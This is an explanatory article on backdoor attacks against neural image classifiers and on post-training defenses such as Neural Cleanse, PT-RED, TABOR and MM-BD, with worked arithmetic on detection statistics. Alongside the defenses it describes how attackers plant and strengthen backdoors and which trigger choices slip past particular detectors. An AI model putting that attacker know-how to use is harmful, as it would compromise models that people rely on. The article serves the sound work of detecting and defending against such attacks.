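# Backdoor-agnostic and trigger-inversion defenses against Trojans in neural networks

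## How a backdoor is planted and what a defender can look for

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but produces the attacker's chosen output when an input carries the trigger, a pattern or transformation that the attacker also chose. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute several layers of intermediate numbers, called internal features, and then a score for each class, called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities and outputs the most probable class.

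Many people and organizations run networks that somebody else trained, so they have reason to check them for backdoors. Trigger-inversion defenses use optimization to reconstruct a possible trigger from the finished model, which requires assuming something about how a trigger alters an image. Backdoor-agnostic defenses don't make this assumption and rely on other traces of the attack. Their assumptions are mostly about how the network reacts to its trigger.

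The standard example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who worked with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car's camera and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and labeled these copies as speed-limit signs. After training, the network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on images without the square was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network trained without these copies. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

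A user who tests such a model on clean images will notice almost nothing. The average accuracy hides some damage, since accuracy fell from 88.3 to 82.9 percent on speed-limit signs but rose from 91.0 to 93.3 percent on warning signs. To see these changes, a user would need the same network trained without the backdoor, and would then have no reason to use the backdoored model.

Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make an untampered network err. Wang, Yao and colleagues write in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial change works on only one image, whereas a backdoor trigger works on many because somebody built the response into the network. However, researchers have also found "universal" perturbations, single changes that cause errors on most images in a network nobody attacked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training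 Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, count these as a natural kind of backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program called TrojAI, use the term "natural Trojan" for weaknesses that a network acquires by learning a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Finding a trigger-like weakness therefore does not by itself show that someone attacked the network.

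### The defender who has only the finished model

*Training-phase* defenses clean the training data or change the learning procedure. *Inference-phase* defenses inspect incoming images while the model is in use. *Post-training* defenses examine the finished model before anyone relies on it. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) still uses this grouping. Backdoor-agnostic and trigger-inversion detectors belong mainly to the post-training stage.

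A post-training defender has the least evidence, because the poisoned images are in the training data and triggered images arrive only once the network is in use. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) point out in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* that any remaining information about the backdoor is latent in the network's weights. According to Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) in *MM-BD*, some post-training detectors rely on assumptions about the trigger's form because the defender never sees an actual trigger.

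Defenders often have to inspect a model without access to its training data. A company may buy a model without any right to see the data, and the data behind an old system may be lost. Xiang and colleagues add the case of a phone app that millions of people use, where one successful inspection could expose a widespread attack. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organizations get models from vendors and open repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were made.

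In the usual threat model, the defender has full access to the network and its weights. The defender does not know whether an attack took place, what the trigger looks like or which classes it involves, and has no clean model for the same task for comparison. Most methods also assume the defender has a small set of correctly labeled clean images. Li and colleagues, for instance, allow ten images per class, which is enough to test candidate triggers but far too few to train a new network. Some detectors need no images. A defender who detects a backdoor can discard the model, or try to repair it if there is no replacement.

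Assumptions about the attacker vary more. Wang, Xiang and colleagues distinguish a basic attacker, who can only add poisoned images to the training set, from an advanced one, who can train a surrogate model or even control the whole training process. Their adaptive attacker controls training and also knows the defense in full. A defense's detection rate against the basic attacker is weak evidence of how well it will detect the adaptive attacker's backdoors.

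### Injection route and incorporation mechanism

"How a backdoor was planted" can mean how it got into the model (the *injection route*) or what operation puts the trigger into an image (the *incorporation mechanism*). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, classifies these separately, as injection stage and trigger type.

Poisoning the training data is the least demanding way to plant a backdoor, since the attacker only needs to contribute training images. An attacker who controls training can also adjust settings such as the step size, which Gu and colleagues had to do for some of their attacks to work. They assume the attacker can do this because the user has outsourced training. An attacker can also edit the weights of a trained network directly. Gu and colleagues did this to strengthen an existing backdoor in a traffic-sign network. They found neurons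 that responded only to the trigger and multiplied those neurons' input weights by 20. Then they retrained the network's last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Without the multiplication, the retrained network scored 74.9 percent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. With it, the scores were 68.3 and 45.1 percent. The backdoor survived retraining in both cases, and the edit made it more harmful but also lowered accuracy on clean signs.

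An attacker may also alter the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. Gu and colleagues rule this out because the user specifies the architecture in their scenario. But Reese and colleagues include both weight manipulation and architecture backdoors among the ways of placing Trojans in TrojAI's test models.

The method of planting a backdoor and the form of its trigger can vary independently. An attacker could have planted the yellow-square backdoor in the traffic-sign network by poisoning images or by editing weights, and poisoned images can carry a square, a faint texture or a slight distortion. A detector's performance may depend heavily on one of these choices but not on the other.

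### What a trigger does to the pixels

Wang, Xiang and colleagues give formulas for the three most common incorporation mechanisms. In these formulas, x is the original image, x′ is the same image with the trigger added, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

*Patch replacement* overwrites part of the image:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u

Here u holds the pixel values of the trigger, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The yellow square is one such patch.

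*Blending* mixes the trigger with the image that is already there:

x′ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ u

The blending factor α lies between 0 and 1, and a small α makes the trigger faint. At α = 1 the formula becomes patch replacement.

*Additive perturbation* adds the same small pattern v to every image:

x′ = [x + v]_c

The brackets with the subscript c stand for clipping, which pulls any value outside the permitted range back to its edge.

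The difference between these operations matters a good deal for detection. For example, a pixel at the same position might have the value 0.40 in one photograph and 0.80 in another. The patch and the blended trigger both have the value 0.90 there. The blend uses α = 0.15, and the additive trigger adds 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Li and colleagues used both settings in their experiments.

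| Mechanism | Pixel at 0.40 becomes | Change | Pixel at 0.80 becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch replacement | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Blending, α = 0.15 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.815 | 0.015 |
| Additive, 2/255 | 0.408 | 0.008 | 0.808 | 0.008 |

Patch replacement changes each pixel under the mask by u − x, where u is the patch's value and x is the image's. A patch value of 0.90 therefore raises a pixel of 0.40 by 0.50, but a pixel of 0.80 by only 0.10. Blending scales the same difference down by α, so its effect also depends on the image. Only the additive trigger makes the same change to every image, apart from clipping. If the attacker used a patch, a defender who searches for one fixed pattern to add to all images cannot reproduce its effect exactly. Adding 0.50 turns the darker pixel into 0.90 as required, but it raises the brighter one to 1.30, which is clipped to 1.00.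 The search may still find an approximation that fools the network, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Other mechanisms have no fixed pattern that can be pasted onto or added to every image. *Warping* bends the image slightly without adding a foreign object, so the change at each pixel depends on the pixels near it. *Sample-specific* triggers give each image its own pattern. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that these patterns still share features once the network has processed them, even though their pixels differ. If so, a defender could search the network's internal features for what the patterns share, which a search among pixels would miss. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* nonetheless lists sample-specific triggers among the practical gaps, along with attacks on parameters and hardware.

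Mechanisms also differ in how easily a network learns them. Li and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes with 50,000 training images. For patches, blends and additive patterns, they poisoned 100 images in each of nine source classes. To make the warping attack about as effective, they poisoned 900 per class, or about 16 percent of the training set. An attacker who relies on data poisoning therefore has to alter many more images to use the subtler warp.

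A defender could in principle run one inversion method for each mechanism. Li and colleagues object that there is no limit to the possible mechanisms, because an attacker with access to digital images can apply any mathematical operation to them. An ensemble of inversion methods would therefore take considerable resources to build and would still miss mechanisms that nobody had thought to include.

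### Which classes the attack connects

The true class of a triggered image is its source class, and the class the attacker wants the network to output is the target class. The stop-sign attack is *one-to-one*, with a single source and a single target. In an *all-to-one* attack, the trigger makes the network assign images of every other class to one target. In an *all-to-all* attack, every class is a source with its own target. Gu and colleagues built an all-to-all attack on handwritten digits in which the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one, and the attack failed on only 0.56 percent of triggered digits.

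These configurations determine how much a defender has to search. A model with ten classes has ten possible targets but 90 ordered pairs of source and target, and one with 100 classes has 100 targets and 9,900 pairs. Searching by target alone takes less computation and suits the all-to-one attack, but it can miss a one-to-one attack, because a trigger that works only on stop signs will not convert the images of other classes included in the search. Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that most classes are free of any backdoor, reasoning that an attacker who plants many risks discovery. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so the defender has no clean majority to compare a suspicious class with.

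In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker poisons only images from the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds no error. In the traffic-sign example, the attacker would put the yellow square on speed-limit signs. A network could learn to classify those images from the sign alone, so the attacker may add noise that weakens the sign's ordinary features or poison a large share of the class. Li and colleagues note that both measures can make the attack easier to notice than one with false labels.

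### Measuring the attack and the detector

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. In the stop-sign case, it is 90.3 percent. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A working backdoor combines a high ASR with a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor. Experimenters check both before they test a detector, since a failed attack leaves little to detect.

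A drop in accuracy on triggered images can overstate a backdoor's effect, because the trigger may make images harder to classify even without a backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, adding a yellow square to the signs lowered a clean network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 percent. Another network had a random-target backdoor, which makes it assign triggered signs to any wrong class, and its accuracy fell from 86.4 to 1.3 percent. The square alone accounts for eight points of that drop, so only the rest is due to the backdoor.

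*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) lists these measures for detectors: the true positive rate (the share of attacked cases flagged), the false positive rate (the share of clean cases flagged) and the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the first against the second. If a detector gives each model a score, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two backdoored models score 5 and 3 and two clean models score 4 and 1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

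The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors over a large collection of models. A defender with only one model still has to decide whether it contains a backdoor, and has no clean models for calibrating a threshold. Many detectors therefore compute a statistic for every class of that model and check whether one class is an outlier.

### Two tests for a class that stands apart

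The *MAD anomaly score* measures distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation, a gauge of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced it to backdoor detection in Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for the smallest patch able to send images to each class. Suppose such a search on a ten-class model gives these trigger sizes:

95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 110, 101, 99, 30

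The median is 99.5, and the median distance of the ten values from it, the MAD, is 2.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation, assuming normally distributed data, and gives 3.7065. The value 30 lies 69.5 below the median, so its score is 69.5 / 3.7065, or about 18.75, which is above the cut-off of 2. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same value would score only 2.8, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

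The value 110 has a score of 2.8, which also exceeds the cut-off. Neural Cleanse ignores it because only an unusually small trigger is suspicious under that method. A detector whose statistic increases under attack flags unusually large values instead.

A fixed cut-off of 2 does not adjust for the number of classes. If the statistics of a clean model followed a normal distribution with known center and spread, each class would have a 2.3 percent chance of falling below the cut-off. A clean model with ten classes would then give a false alarm about one time in five, and a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes would produce around 29 false flags by chance. Wang, Yao and colleagues found 23 flagged classes in such a model, besides the class they had attacked. They interpreted these classes as more vulnerable than the rest. That may be true, but chance alone would produce a similar count.

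The *order-statistic p-value* builds the number of classes into the test. It applies to statistics that are large for a suspicious class, such as the reciprocal of a trigger's size or the margin that MM-BD uses (one class's logit minus the largest logit among the others). Wang, Xiang and colleagues set the largest value r aside and fit a distribution to the rest, typically a Gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long right tail. Let H(r) be the probability under this distribution that a single clean class scores no higher than r. With K classes the p-value is

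p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1)

H(r)^(K−1) is the chance that K − 1 independent clean classes all stay at or below r, so p is the chance that at least one exceeds it. The test flags a backdoor when p falls below 0.05. With ten classes, H(r)^9 must exceed 0.95, so H(r) must exceed about 0.994. A class at the 95th percentile, which would look significant in isolation, has a p-value of 0.37. With 100 classes, the threshold for H(r) rises to about 0.9995.

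The threshold sets the false positive rate only roughly, for two reasons. First, the largest of ten independent values calls for an exponent of 10, and using 9 gives a clean model a false positive rate of about 5.5 percent even when H is known exactly. Second, the defender has to estimate H from nine numbers and then use its 99.4th percentile. Nine numbers contain almost no information about a percentile that extreme, so the result depends mostly on the choice of a Gamma distribution.

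Leaving out the largest values can also distort the fitted distribution. PT-RED, a method by Xiang and colleagues, searches for a small additive trigger for each pair of classes and excludes as many of the largest statistics as one attacked target could account for. Xiang and colleagues warn against fitting the remainder as though it were a complete sample, since some of the excluded values may well be clean. They fit a distribution conditional on lying below the excluded values and recover the full distribution from that. Their exponent is K(K − 1), the number of ordered class pairs. A later variant, in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020), sets aside the statistics of one possible target class at a time, computes a p-value with exponent K − 1 for each, and corrects the smallest p-value for the K classes tried.

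### Inversion and agnosticism

In trigger inversion, the defender optimizes a candidate trigger on the trained model until applying it to clean images makes the model assign them to a chosen class, then judges whether that trigger is suspicious. A backdoor-agnostic defense is one that is meant to work regardless of the incorporation mechanism. The two families overlap because the first is defined by its procedure and the second by its design aim.

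Most inversion methods assume a particular way of embedding the trigger when they optimize for it. Neural Cleanse uses the mask formula and lets the mask take any value between 0 and 1, so it covers both patches and blends. PT-RED uses the additive formula. MM-BD is clearly an agnostic method because it looks for an abnormally large margin without reconstructing a trigger. Its rationale still depends partly on how the backdoor is planted. Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the large margin because the network overfits to a pattern that recurs throughout the poisoned images, but an attacker who edits weights by hand does not have to repeat a pattern in this way.

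Avoiding trigger inversion does not by itself make a detector backdoor-agnostic. Some researchers train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, but Wang, Xiang and colleagues caution that such a classifier may fail on trigger types it was not trained on.

Li and colleagues rightly describe their method, CEPA, as both a trigger-inversion and a backdoor-agnostic defense. It estimates a trigger as a common shift in the network's internal features, while the change to the pixels may differ from image to image. Xiang and colleagues had made a similar but more modest claim in 2019, with a proof of concept that a generalized form of their additive search also detects multiplicative triggers and patches.

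## Neural Cleanse and PT-RED: searching for a trigger of an assumed form

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED both treat a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean network, a single change that sends many different images to the same class usually has to be large, because it must outweigh the images' original content. In a backdoored network, a small change is enough, because the attacker's trigger already works and the smallest working change can't be larger than the trigger. A defender can therefore search for the smallest working change for each class and check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

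To run such a search, the defender must decide what kind of change to look for, how to measure its size, and which images the change must cause the network to misclassify. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED differ on all three.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m. They apply it to an image x with the patch-replacement formula, using Δ in place of u, to get the altered image x′. The pattern has a value for every pixel in each color channel. The mask has one value per pixel, shared by all three channels. The mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so an optimizer can adjust them gradually.

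For each possible target class t, the method then minimizes the following quantity over m and Δ, using the defender's clean images:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network f gives class t a high probability. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, multiplied by a weight λ. This penalty pushes the optimizer to alter as little of the image as possible. Without it, the optimizer could set the whole mask to 1 and replace every image with a picture of class t, which would not be evidence of a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the change moves more than 99 percent of the clean images into class t.

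The search runs once per class, so a network with K classes yields K candidate triggers and K mask sizes. The method flags a class if its mask is unusually small, with an anomaly score above 2 based on the median absolute deviation.

Neural Cleanse tested this method on six backdoored networks and a clean counterpart of each. The paper poisoned four of the networks using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1 percent of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from the earlier Trojan Attack work, which designed the trigger to activate particular neurons strongly. All six backdoored networks scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. Six networks are a small sample, but the method also detected squares filled with random colors in all four tasks where it was tried.

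The recovered triggers were often smaller than the planted ones:

| Network | Pixels in the planted trigger | L1 norm of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four poisoned networks, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it was elsewhere and looked different, but still worked on more than 97.5 percent of images. The search finds the smallest change that exploits the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that when the Trojan Attack retuned specific neurons, it also affected others, so a wider range of patterns could set off the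 backdoor.

Neural Cleanse misses large triggers because the mask it recovers for the target class is then about as large as the masks for clean classes. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it detected white squares only up to 14 by 14. The limit depends on how much an image must change for the network to assign it to a clean class. Detectable triggers could cover up to 39 percent of the image in the YouTube network, which has 1,283 classes, but only 18 percent for handwritten digits.

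Planting many backdoors also defeats the method. When Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, each with its own trigger, the anomaly score became unreliable because there were too many small masks for any one to be an outlier. The search still found smaller masks for all the attacked classes than for the clean ones, so a defender who inspected the recovered triggers might still have noticed the attack.

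The running time grows with the number of classes. A search took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in total. Because the ranking of classes by mask size settled after about ten steps, Wang, Yao and colleagues stopped most searches early. They completed only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and for 100 random classes, which they needed to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This reduced the total time to 1.3 hours.

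### PT-RED

Xiang and colleagues designed PT-RED for triggers too faint for a person to notice. They drew on research on adversarial examples, which suggests that in a clean network, a single perturbation that changes the classification of every image in a class must be much larger than one that changes the classification of just one image. If a tiny perturbation can make the network assign every image in one class to another class, someone may have trained the network to respond to it.

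For each source class s and target class t, they look for the smallest perturbation v that solves this problem:

minimize d(v), subject to: the network assigns at least a share π of the images [x + v]_c from class s to class t

The function d measures the size of v, usually by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels and color channels. In most of the experiments, π is 0.8.

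An optimizer can't solve this problem directly, because the share of converted images jumps as images cross from one class to another. The method instead increases the average probability that the network gives to class t. It starts with v = 0, takes small steps in the direction that raises this probability, and stops as soon as the share of converted images reaches π. Starting at zero and stopping early keeps the perturbation small without an explicit penalty on its size. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, but the detector only needs the perturbation for the attacked pair to be much smaller than the rest.

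A network with ten classes requires 90 searches. The method applies the order-statistic p-value to the reciprocals of the resulting norms. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it flags the network as backdoored only if the largest of the 90 reciprocals exceeds about the 99.94th percentile of the fitted distribution.

Xiang and colleagues tested PT-RED on CIFAR-10 with four groups of 25 networks, giving the defender 100 clean images per class. One group had a trigger that altered four pixels, with automobiles as the only source class and trucks as the target. Two groups had a faint chessboard pattern across the entire image, one with automobiles as the only source and the other with all nine non-target classes as sources. The last group was clean. PT-RED found the correct pair of classes in 92 percent of the networks in each single-source group and in all of those in the nine-source group. It raised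 no false alarms on the 25 clean networks, but that result is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11 percent.

These rates depended heavily on which statistics the method used to fit its distribution. When Xiang and colleagues fitted it to all 90 statistics instead of excluding the nine largest, the detection rates fell to 48, 44 and 52 percent. Including the statistics from the attack shifted the fitted distribution toward them, so they no longer looked extreme.

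An effect they call "collateral damage" makes this problem worse. In many networks where they had attacked only automobile images, the trigger also caused images from other classes to be misclassified as the target class. Several source-target pairs with the same target then need only a small perturbation, and the detector may identify the wrong source class. This accounts for the errors on the single-source chessboard pattern. If a detection counts as correct whenever the target class is right, the rate rises from 92 to 100 percent.

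Similar classes could also cause errors. If a clean network already confuses two classes, a smaller perturbation is enough to move the remaining images from one class to the other. Xiang and colleagues propose estimating how much the existing confusion reduces the perturbation needed and adding that amount to the measured size. But they concede that two classes can be very similar without the network confusing them often, and such a pair could look like a backdoor even after the correction.

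### Where the assumptions enter

| | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|
| How the trigger enters the image | It replaces pixels or blends with them | It adds the same values to every image |
| What makes it small | A low sum of mask values | A low L2 norm of the change |
| Which images it must convert | Those of all classes except the target | Those of one source class at a time |

The equation that applies the trigger limits what the search can find. Both methods use a fixed pattern in a fixed position, so neither can represent a trigger that changes an image's style or bends its lines. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues argue more generally that existing inversion methods assume static pixel patterns and fail to detect triggers such as style transformations.

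Even when the equation is suitable, Neural Cleanse's results depend on how it measures the trigger's size. Xiang and colleagues ran it on their own networks with its usual L1 norm and with the L2 norm. On the single-source chessboard, using the L2 norm raised the detection rate from 16 to 64 percent, but it also raised the false alarm rate on clean networks from 16 to 28 percent.

The choice of source classes had the largest effect in these tests. With the L1 norm, Neural Cleanse detected every network in which the chessboard trigger worked on all nine non-target classes, but only 16 percent of those in which the attacker had used a single source class. A single-source trigger causes the network to assign only about 11 percent of the images in the search to the target class, and getting the rest misclassified that way usually takes a larger mask. Neural Cleanse can still succeed if collateral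 damage has spread the backdoor to other classes.

These figures come from the inventors of a competing method, who fixed λ in advance and required 80 percent of images to change class. The original Neural Cleanse adjusts λ as it runs and aims for 99 percent. This difference may partly explain the false alarm rate of 16 percent, since Wang, Yao and colleagues had no false alarms on their six clean networks. But it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 100 and 16 percent, because both groups were tested with the same settings.

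Wang, Yao and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, as PT-RED does, and report that this worked on a network for handwritten digits with one attacked pair. They estimate that this multiplies the computation by the number of classes. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce that factor to the logarithm of the number of classes, but leave the evaluation to future work.

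Xiang and colleagues count the computation differently. A search for one pair uses images of only one class, while a search for one target uses images of all the others, so with the same number of images per class and the same number of steps, both approaches process the same number of images in total. On the networks with the four-pixel trigger, PT-RED took less time than Neural Cleanse, averaging 698 seconds compared with 912. It still requires a lot of computation when there are many classes. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared PT-RED with their own MM-BD on datasets with more classes, such as CIFAR-100, which has 100, they searched only by target because repeated experiments on all pairs would have taken too long. This shortcut gives up the separate treatment of source classes that distinguishes PT-RED.

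### A patch and a chessboard under both measures

A 32-by-32 color image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. Suppose one attacker replaces a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, changing the values under it by 0.4 on average. Another adds the faint chessboard pattern defined by Xiang and colleagues, which brightens exactly one of any two adjacent pixels in all three channels. This changes 512 pixels, in this example by 2/255 (about 0.0078) per channel.

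The patch alters 9 × 3 = 27 values and the chessboard alters 512 × 3 = 1,536. Their L2 norms are:

patch: √27 × 0.4 ≈ 2.08

chessboard: √1,536 × 0.0078 ≈ 0.31

| Trigger | Pixels altered | L2 norm of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch | 9 | 2.08 |
| Chessboard at 2/255 | 512 | 0.31 |

The patch alters very few pixels and the chessboard alters half the image, but the chessboard's L2 norm is 0.31, nearly seven times smaller than the patch's 2.08. To judge whether these norms are small, a defender needs to know how large a perturbation clean classes require. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, unattacked class pairs needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 1.24, which is well above the chessboard's norm and well below the patch's.

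Going by these numbers, PT-RED should detect the chessboard and miss the patch, and Xiang and colleagues did find that the additive search failed on patch replacement. But the norm of the planted trigger doesn't by itself determine whether PT-RED detects it. When they planted a much stronger chessboard with a norm of 1.2, PT-RED still detected it in all 25 networks. The recovered patterns were chessboards with a norm of only about 0.10, because the networks also responded to a far weaker version. A patch is harder to imitate because no fixed addition matches it on every image.

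In the other direction, the mismatch is less clear than the count of 512 pixels suggests. Neural Cleanse can set each mask value anywhere between 0 and 1. If it could use only 0 or 1, the mask values would add up to 512 for the chessboard and 9 for the patch. But a white pattern needs a mask value of only about 0.016 to brighten a medium-gray pixel of 0.5 by 2/255, and over 512 pixels this adds up to about 8, slightly less than the total for the patch. The resulting imitation of the chessboard is imperfect, since the same mask would brighten a dark pixel of 0.1 by 0.014 and a light pixel of 0.9 by only 0.0016. It is apparently good enough in some cases, given that Neural Cleanse detected every nine-source chessboard. The mask formula alone therefore can't explain why Neural Cleanse failed on single-source chessboards.

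In the generalized version of their search, Xiang and colleagues added the perturbation to the output of the network's first convolutional layer instead of to the image. This version detected 88 percent of the networks with the four-pixel trigger and all of those with chessboard triggers, again with no false alarms. Both versions detected a backdoor that multiplied every second pixel by 1.02, but only the generalized one detected patch triggers.

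### Adding constraints: TABOR and ABS

A search with few constraints may find a small trigger in a clean network. Xiang and colleagues observed this with Neural Cleanse, as did Guo and colleagues, whose 2019 method, TABOR, extends it. TABOR keeps the objective of Neural Cleanse but adds penalties for triggers that are too large, consist of scattered pixels or lie away from the edge of the image. It also assumes that the trigger doesn't cover the object to be classified.

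These penalties help if the attacker has put a compact patch in a corner. But they also penalize real triggers such as a pair of glasses on a face, a sticker in the middle of a stop sign, or a set of separate marks. TABOR also keeps the assumption that every class except the target is a source.

According to Wang, Xiang and colleagues, ABS relies on the observation that a backdoor gives some neurons abnormally large activations, and it needs several settings to identify those neurons. It then reconstructs a trigger, as other inversion methods do. Any kind of trigger could in principle cause such activations, but Wang, Xiang and colleagues classify ABS as a method for patch and blend triggers, not additive ones. Like Neural Cleanse and TABOR, it assumes that all classes other than the target class are sources.

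### Visible objects of unknown shape

An attacker may use an ordinary object as a trigger, such as a tennis ball next to a dog. The L2 norm of such a trigger is too large for PT-RED. Neural Cleanse has to find the object's shape and colors at the same time, and the result depends on λ. If λ is too large, the trigger it finds fails to convert enough images, and if λ is too small, the mask spreads over much of the image.

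*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) avoids this difficulty by fixing the size of the trigger and measuring how well it can work. For each pair of source and target classes, the method chooses a small square in the same position on every image and optimizes only the pixel values inside it. It then records the share of source images that the network assigns to the target class, which the paper calls the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. It repeats this for several widths, from 3 to 7 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, and averages the results. If the highest average across pairs exceeds a threshold, it flags the network.

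The square doesn't have to match the object's shape, because a network often responds to part of a trigger. When Xiang, Miller and colleagues cropped their triggers to 64 percent of the original size, between 40 and 96 percent of the triggered images were still classified as the target class. At 36 percent, the range was 21 to 73 percent. Cropping around the center may have removed the most important part of some objects, whereas the optimizer can fill the square with whatever works best.

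The square's width has an upper limit because a large enough square could hold a small picture of the target class, which would make even a clean network assign images to that class. The method also needs enough images, because with only a few, the optimizer can find a pattern that happens to work on all of them. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the method clearly separated attacked networks from clean ones only when the defender had more than ten images per class.

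Xiang, Miller and colleagues tested nine attacks, each with one source class, on five datasets. The triggers included a butterfly, a rainbow, bullet holes and sunglasses. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the nine backdoored networks from their clean counterparts, and the highest-scoring pair was always the attacked one. Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine attacks, even though the researchers tuned λ for each attack. The result is encouraging, but they found the range of good thresholds using the same 18 networks on which they report success, and a real defender would not have the nine clean ones.

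The method also assumes that the attacker varied the trigger's position during training, because only then will the network respond to a pattern wherever the defender's square is. Xiang, Miller and colleagues trained a network with the butterfly always in the bottom left corner. The attack succeeded on 99.7 percent of test images when the butterfly was in exactly that position, 47.8 percent when it was one row higher, 14.4 percent when it was one column to the right, and 4.1 percent when it was placed at random.

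They conclude that a fixed position makes an attack weak. This is convincing for physical objects, which an attacker can't place so precisely in front of a camera. But an attacker who edits digital images can put the trigger in the right place every time, so a fixed position doesn't weaken the attack. A defender's square in the top left corner would then probably miss the backdoor. Many standard test attacks use digital triggers in a fixed position, including the white squares on which Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse.

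### What a recovered trigger is good for

Besides indicating whether a network has a backdoor, trigger inversion identifies the target class. PT-RED and the maximum achievable misclassification fraction also identify a source class. A user who has no replacement may then continue to rely on the existing network's other outputs and distrust only predictions of the target class.

A person can also inspect the recovered trigger. A compact white square in a corner is a more specific warning than a high anomaly score, and the user can check incoming images for it. Faint triggers need processing first. Xiang and colleagues had to amplify a recovered chessboard pattern 30 times to make it visible. They only partly recovered a four-pixel trigger, with the perturbation concentrated around one of the four pixels, because changing that area was the most effective way to get the images misclassified.

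Defenders can also use the recovered trigger to repair the network, for example by retraining it to classify images correctly when the trigger is present. How well this works depends on whether the recovered trigger affects the network in the same way as the original. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the average activation of the neurons most involved in each backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, it was 43 on clean images, 304 with the original trigger and 270 with the recovered one. In the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger, it was 2.1 on clean images and 17.1 with the original trigger, but only 8.1 with the recovered one, less than half the original's activation.

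All these benefits depend on the search finding a trigger, but research on gradient shaping has found that attackers can make triggers harder to invert.

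## MM-BD: detecting a backdoor without modeling the trigger

MM-BD, short for "maximum-margin-based backdoor detection", detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. For each class, Wang, Xiang and colleagues search for the input that maximizes the margin between the network's score for that class and its highest score for any other class. If one class has a far larger maximum margin than the rest, they conclude that the network has a backdoor targeting that class. The method doesn't require clean images, a mathematical model of the trigger, or assumptions about the source classes.

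### How the test works

If a network with three classes gives an image the logits 9, 4 and 1, the margin of the top class, its lead over the next-highest logit, is 5. MM-BD estimates the largest margin that each class c can reach on any permitted input:

r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

Here g_c(x) is the logit of class c on input x. The search covers every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, including images that look like noise to a person. It works as follows:

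1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Change the pixels in small steps in the direction that raises the margin of class c, and move any value that leaves the permitted range back to its edge. Stop when the margin changes by less than one part in 100,000 from one step to the next.
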